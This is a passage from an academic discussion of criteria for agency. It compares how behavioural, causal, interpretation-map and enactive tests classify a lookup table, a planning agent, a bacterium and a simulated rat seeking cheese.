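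Tests of behaviour and tests of causes give different results for the lookup table. The table does whatever the planner does, so the behaviour-only approach classifies them alike. Wilson and colleagues' criteria exclude the table because it has no beliefs or preferences to act on. Changing the planner's preferences would not change the table's actions. The planner's preferences arguably did cause those actions indirectly, through whoever copied the planner's choices into the table. That is a reason to count a planner that prepares its own table as an agent, as in the earlier discussion of KL control, but not the table alone, because it can't weigh options.

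Whether the table passes Biehl and Virgo's test depends on its memory. If its internal state records everything it has observed, it passes, because the interpretation map can assign the planner's corresponding belief to each record. But suppose both systems stop once they have found the cheese, and a smaller table enters the same "stop" state whichever arm held it. Under the original POMDP, this one state would have to stand for both certainty that the cheese is on the left and certainty that it is on the right. The smaller table therefore fails, although it behaves identically. The later version of the theory, which permits forgetting, would let the "stop" state stand for "left or right".

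Several of these tests give the opposite result for a bacterium. It is the standard enactive example of an agent, although López-Díaz and Gershenson's condition would also require it to anticipate. Under Wilson and colleagues' criteria, the result depends on how the cell chooses its movements. The simplified bacterium that Corcoran and colleagues imagined fails because it doesn't predict where its movements will lead, whereas Tschantz's simulated one passes. Under Biehl and Virgo's test, too much noise inside the cell would rule out any interpretation on which it both swims and tumbles, so a living cell could fail even though a reliable thermostat passes.

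Wilson and colleagues disagree most directly with the enactive theorists about the simulated rat, because the two groups ask different questions about its preferences. Wilson and colleagues ask whether the preference for cheese makes the rat turn right, which one can check by changing C. The enactive theorists ask why cheese should be good for this rat at all, which no experiment on C would answer. An animal that plans its way to food passes both tests.
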